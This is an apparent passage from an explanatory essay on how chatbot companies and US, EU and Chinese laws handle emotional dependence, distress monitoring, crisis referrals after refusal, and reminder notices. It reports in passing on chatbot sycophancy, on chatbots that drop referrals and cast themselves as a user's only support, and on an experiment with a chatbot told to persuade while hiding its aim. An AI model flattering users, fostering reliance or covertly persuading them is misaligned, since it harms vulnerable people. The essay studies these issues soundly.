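OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week show possible signs of heightened attachment. Because these users are so rare, most of a detector's flags would be false, as in the earlier stress example. Even if the detector caught 90% of these users and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases.

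OpenAI reroutes some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer, so a false positive can change the tone of the replies to a user who was only joking. The change can hurt a user who is attached to the chatbot, even if the detector was right. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes the same reaction to updates, with users writing that they were "pushed away" by a virtual companion.

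### Watching for distress

Some risks become visible only over many messages. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed long conversations among the situations where the company's safeguards could fall short. OpenAI later reported over 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations about self-harm. It also uses "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise danger that builds over time, currently only for self-harm and harm to others. In OpenAI's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries.

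So the summaries seem to reduce the quality of ordinary chats only a little. But they depend on the system keeping track of people's worst moments, which someone comparing two replies wouldn't notice. Companies also differ in how plainly they explain such monitoring. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) examines major US AI companies' policies on referring users to the authorities. Its evaluators recorded whether each company had told users how it examines conversations, and they did not count a clause that merely reserved the right to find a violation.

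Monitoring can also involve other people. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI promised to notify parents who link their account to their teenager's when the system detects that the teenager is in acute distress. This might save a life, but it might also stop a teenager from confiding in the chatbot at all. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher interviewed by Higley (2026) in *Ask the expert* for Michigan State University, explains that many people open up to chatbots because they believe a chatbot won't judge them or turn others against them.

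### Anthropic's guidance and Character.AI's limits

Anthropic's constitution for Claude accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and Claude has to judge from the conversation whether that applies. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, the constitution says Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. This happens in Claude's ordinary replies, without a timer or pop-up.

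Anthropic's constitution explains why Anthropic avoids a simple rule of recommending professional help in every emotional conversation. A model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't serve the person might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. This is a hypothesis about training. The constitution states Anthropic's intentions and concedes that training may not achieve them.

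Anthropic has published results on related problems. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked for relationship guidance. This reduction should help someone who keeps seeking reassurance, but the result doesn't measure whether they stop needing it.

Claude's apps have something closer to a fixed rule for crises. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested them with accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds. When testers signalled a crisis, Claude showed crisis resources, including a way to call or text the US helpline 988 in the app. It maintained this response when testers pushed back or changed the subject.

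The companion app Character.AI relies more on limits. It announced a notice for people who spend an hour on the app, and in October 2025 it said that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by 25 November. Until then, they would have a daily limit that started at two hours and shrank over time. The second rule depends on the user's age, not their state. It reliably prevents long conversations with characters, but a lonely 16-year-old loses the companion even if they have no one else to talk to.

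### After someone turns down a referral

Almost every chatbot now refers users who mention suicidal thoughts to human help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond when users decline a referral. This matters because many people in crisis don't follow up on referrals, and those with worse symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help.

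In September 2026, researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each referral, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. The chatbots differed in how long they kept recommending outside help after the user refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 refusals, compared with 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

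The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never stopped repeating the referral, but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the subject changed. Neither extreme looks right. GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to combining persistent referrals with questions about safety. It kept up the referral through 8.17 refusals on average and asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies after the subject changed.

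Chatbots that gave up sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In one of the scripted refusals, the user said the chatbot was the only one they could really talk to. Accepting that role may comfort someone in the moment, but it encourages the kind of reliance that the companies' own policies warn against.

Instead of repeating the same phone number, a chatbot could ask what makes it hard to call. Courses that train ordinary people to help someone in a suicidal crisis teach them to do this, and it should feel less like rejection. Only 173 (2.0%) of the chatbots' 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked about barriers. Nepal and colleagues note that nobody has tested which kind of follow-up leads people to seek help.

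In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer version persisted less, and in OpenAI's two pairs average persistence fell by about half. Developers may have been trying to make their models less preachy, as Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be, but the audit can't show why persistence fell.

These results seem to contradict Common Sense Media's finding that Claude holds firm, but Nepal and colleagues tested later models through a programming interface, without the extra instructions and safety layers that a consumer app may add, and their simulated user had no stated age. Both findings can be true. If they are, much of the protection lies in the app and may be missing from other companies' products built on the same model.

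### Do reminders work?

A break reminder could help someone who has lost track of time, and a notice that the chatbot isn't human could help someone who has forgotten that. The best available experiment suggests that few people have forgotten it.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" card and a banner throughout the chat. The third saw the card, the banner and the chatbot's instructions, which told it to persuade participants and hide that aim.

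| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, although 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. It added no new information, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Revealing the chatbot's aim halved its influence. The equivalent for a companion app might be a notice that the company earns more when conversations last longer, but the experiment did not test one. Disclosure may also affect attachment that grows over months differently from an opinion about policy.

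Disclosing intent also has a drawback. People who saw the instructions rated the chatbot about five points colder and more manipulative. A sleep app that discloses that it is designed to get its user to bed could become somewhat less effective in the same way, as Yeung expected of the cafeteria sign.

Notices might also do harm. Campos-Castillo and the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius argue that people attached to chatbots already know they are not talking to a person, and that reminding isolated people could deepen their distress. In the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius says reminding them "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". They also suggest that a vulnerable user might want to "join" the chatbot in its own reality. Their opinion paper draws on earlier research and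 reports no trial in which notices made anyone worse.

Other researchers are more hopeful. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports on a study whose researchers think reminders within the chat could help, partly because some users don't know that chatbots aren't real. Both groups may be right about different people. A notice could correct a 12-year-old who thinks a chatbot is real, but it might not help a widower who chose his companion knowing it was a program, and it could remind him daily of that and of his wife's death.

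There is even less evidence for break reminders, and their usual timing looks wrong. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* describes a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, more than 90% of whom said their sessions lasted less than an hour. A reminder after three hours of continuous use would not reach them. Someone who opens an app eight times a day for 20 minutes each time spends two hours and 40 minutes on it without one long session. Milton and colleagues suggest that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how that changes over time, may indicate dependence better than session length does.

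A developer could settle much of this within a few months by randomly assigning adult users to no reminder, a break reminder, a "not human" notice or a notice about the company's incentives, then comparing their sleep, loneliness and use of the product. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would keep adjusting when and how its reminders appear, so it presumably already has some of the data.

### What the laws require

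The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is one of the first two US state laws on companion chatbots. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it isn't one. Operators must also publish a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which has to include referral to crisis services. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

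New York's law requires that all users be told they are not communicating with a human. Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), this notice must appear at the start of the day's first interaction and at least every three hours if an interaction continues, so someone who talks to a companion every evening sees at least 365 notices a year. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) also requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service.

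A much stricter New York law for minors, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Violations could lead to damages, the shutdown of a chatbot and the destruction of data, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). A summary that the law firm Fox Rothschild wrote before the signing lists banned features including flattery, emotional appeals, simulated companionship, and emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to the user. It also lists a ban on using personal or health information that the chatbot learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.

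These bans directly address pressure and dependence, and the 12-hour limit protects privacy, but they could interfere with other safeguards. A chatbot that asks a teenager about safety after the conversation has moved on to medieval history might be asking a banned question. One that can't use last week's messages may miss a risk that has built up since. For teenagers who already have a companion, it may stop acting like a friend on New Year's Day. LaCasse adds in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers must offer several ways to check age and delete the age data afterwards, so adults may have to prove their age too.

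Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that distorts people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, either through manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. A clingy goodbye that keeps someone for another minute probably doesn't meet that standard of harm. The Act also bans systems that infer emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit that ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or heartbeat, so it doesn't cover an office chatbot that detects stress from typed words. Since 2 August 2026, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note, providers must also ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI. This kind of disclosure made no difference in their experiment.

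China's regulators have gone furthest on dependence. The draft rules for human-like AI that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 called for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave. Providers would also have to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, step in when these became extreme, and have a person take over if a user spoke of suicide, all of which would require watching users closely.

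| Rule | Interruption and monitoring | Pressure | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Adds reminders for known minors; operators must watch for suicidal thoughts | Missed | Break reminders for known minors |
| New York, all users | Adds notices for everyone; operators must watch for suicidal thoughts | Missed | Only through the notices |
| New York, minors from 2027 | Limits use of older personal information, but adds age checks | Bans flattery and emotional appeals | Bans simulated companionship |
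| EU AI Act | Bans inferring emotions from biometric data at work and in schools | Bans manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Mostly missed |
| China, 2025 draft | Adds reminders and close monitoring | Requires an easy exit | Reminders and intervention |

### Fixed rules or duties to prevent harm

A fixed rule is easy to check. An inspector can leave a chat running for three hours and see whether the reminder appears, without reading anyone's conversations. A small company also knows exactly what to build. Askell and Carlsmith argue similarly that, when guiding a model, clear rules make violations easier to identify and don't depend on anyone's good sense, which matters most when mistakes are severe.

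Companies also tend to do what a rule specifies and little more. The California and New York laws require a referral when someone expresses suicidal thoughts, and the chatbots in the September audit almost always gave one. Neither law specifies what a chatbot should do if the person refuses the referral, and in the audit some chatbots barely persisted while others persisted almost without limit. The audit can't show that the laws caused the uniform first reply.

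A duty tied to outcomes could cover the eight short sessions a day and the badly handled refusal, because the company would have to deal with whatever was hurting people. It would also let a company drop a reminder that upset users. Proving outcomes would be difficult because it would take the kind of trial and sensitive follow-up data described in the previous section, and the company, which knows most about its users, also has the most to lose from a bad result.

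In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that, Levy reports, requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them, and submit to an independent audit. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the package also includes a fixed rule limiting children's chatbot sessions. Auditing how a company manages risk is easier than auditing harm, but a company could pass with thorough paperwork even if its product still makes teenagers lonelier.

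From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but not whether those referrals helped. If the number doubles from 10,000 to 20,000, users may be in more distress, the detector may have improved, or it may be raising more false alarms. Readers would need more information to interpret the count, such as the number of active users and the share of people who contacted a service. The law keeps personal details out of the reports by limiting them to the referral count and the company's protocols, which also excludes most of this information.

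Regulators have learned little from enforcement so far about which approach works. New York can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day under its 2025 law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Californians can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but only if the violation injured them, and a family would struggle to prove that a missing pop-up caused an injury. In the largest state action, eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their older and broader consumer protection statutes, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults. Those statutes don't mention reminders or companions, but they may offer more than the companion laws in California and New York to an adult there whose app begs them not to leave, because neither companion law forbids the begging.
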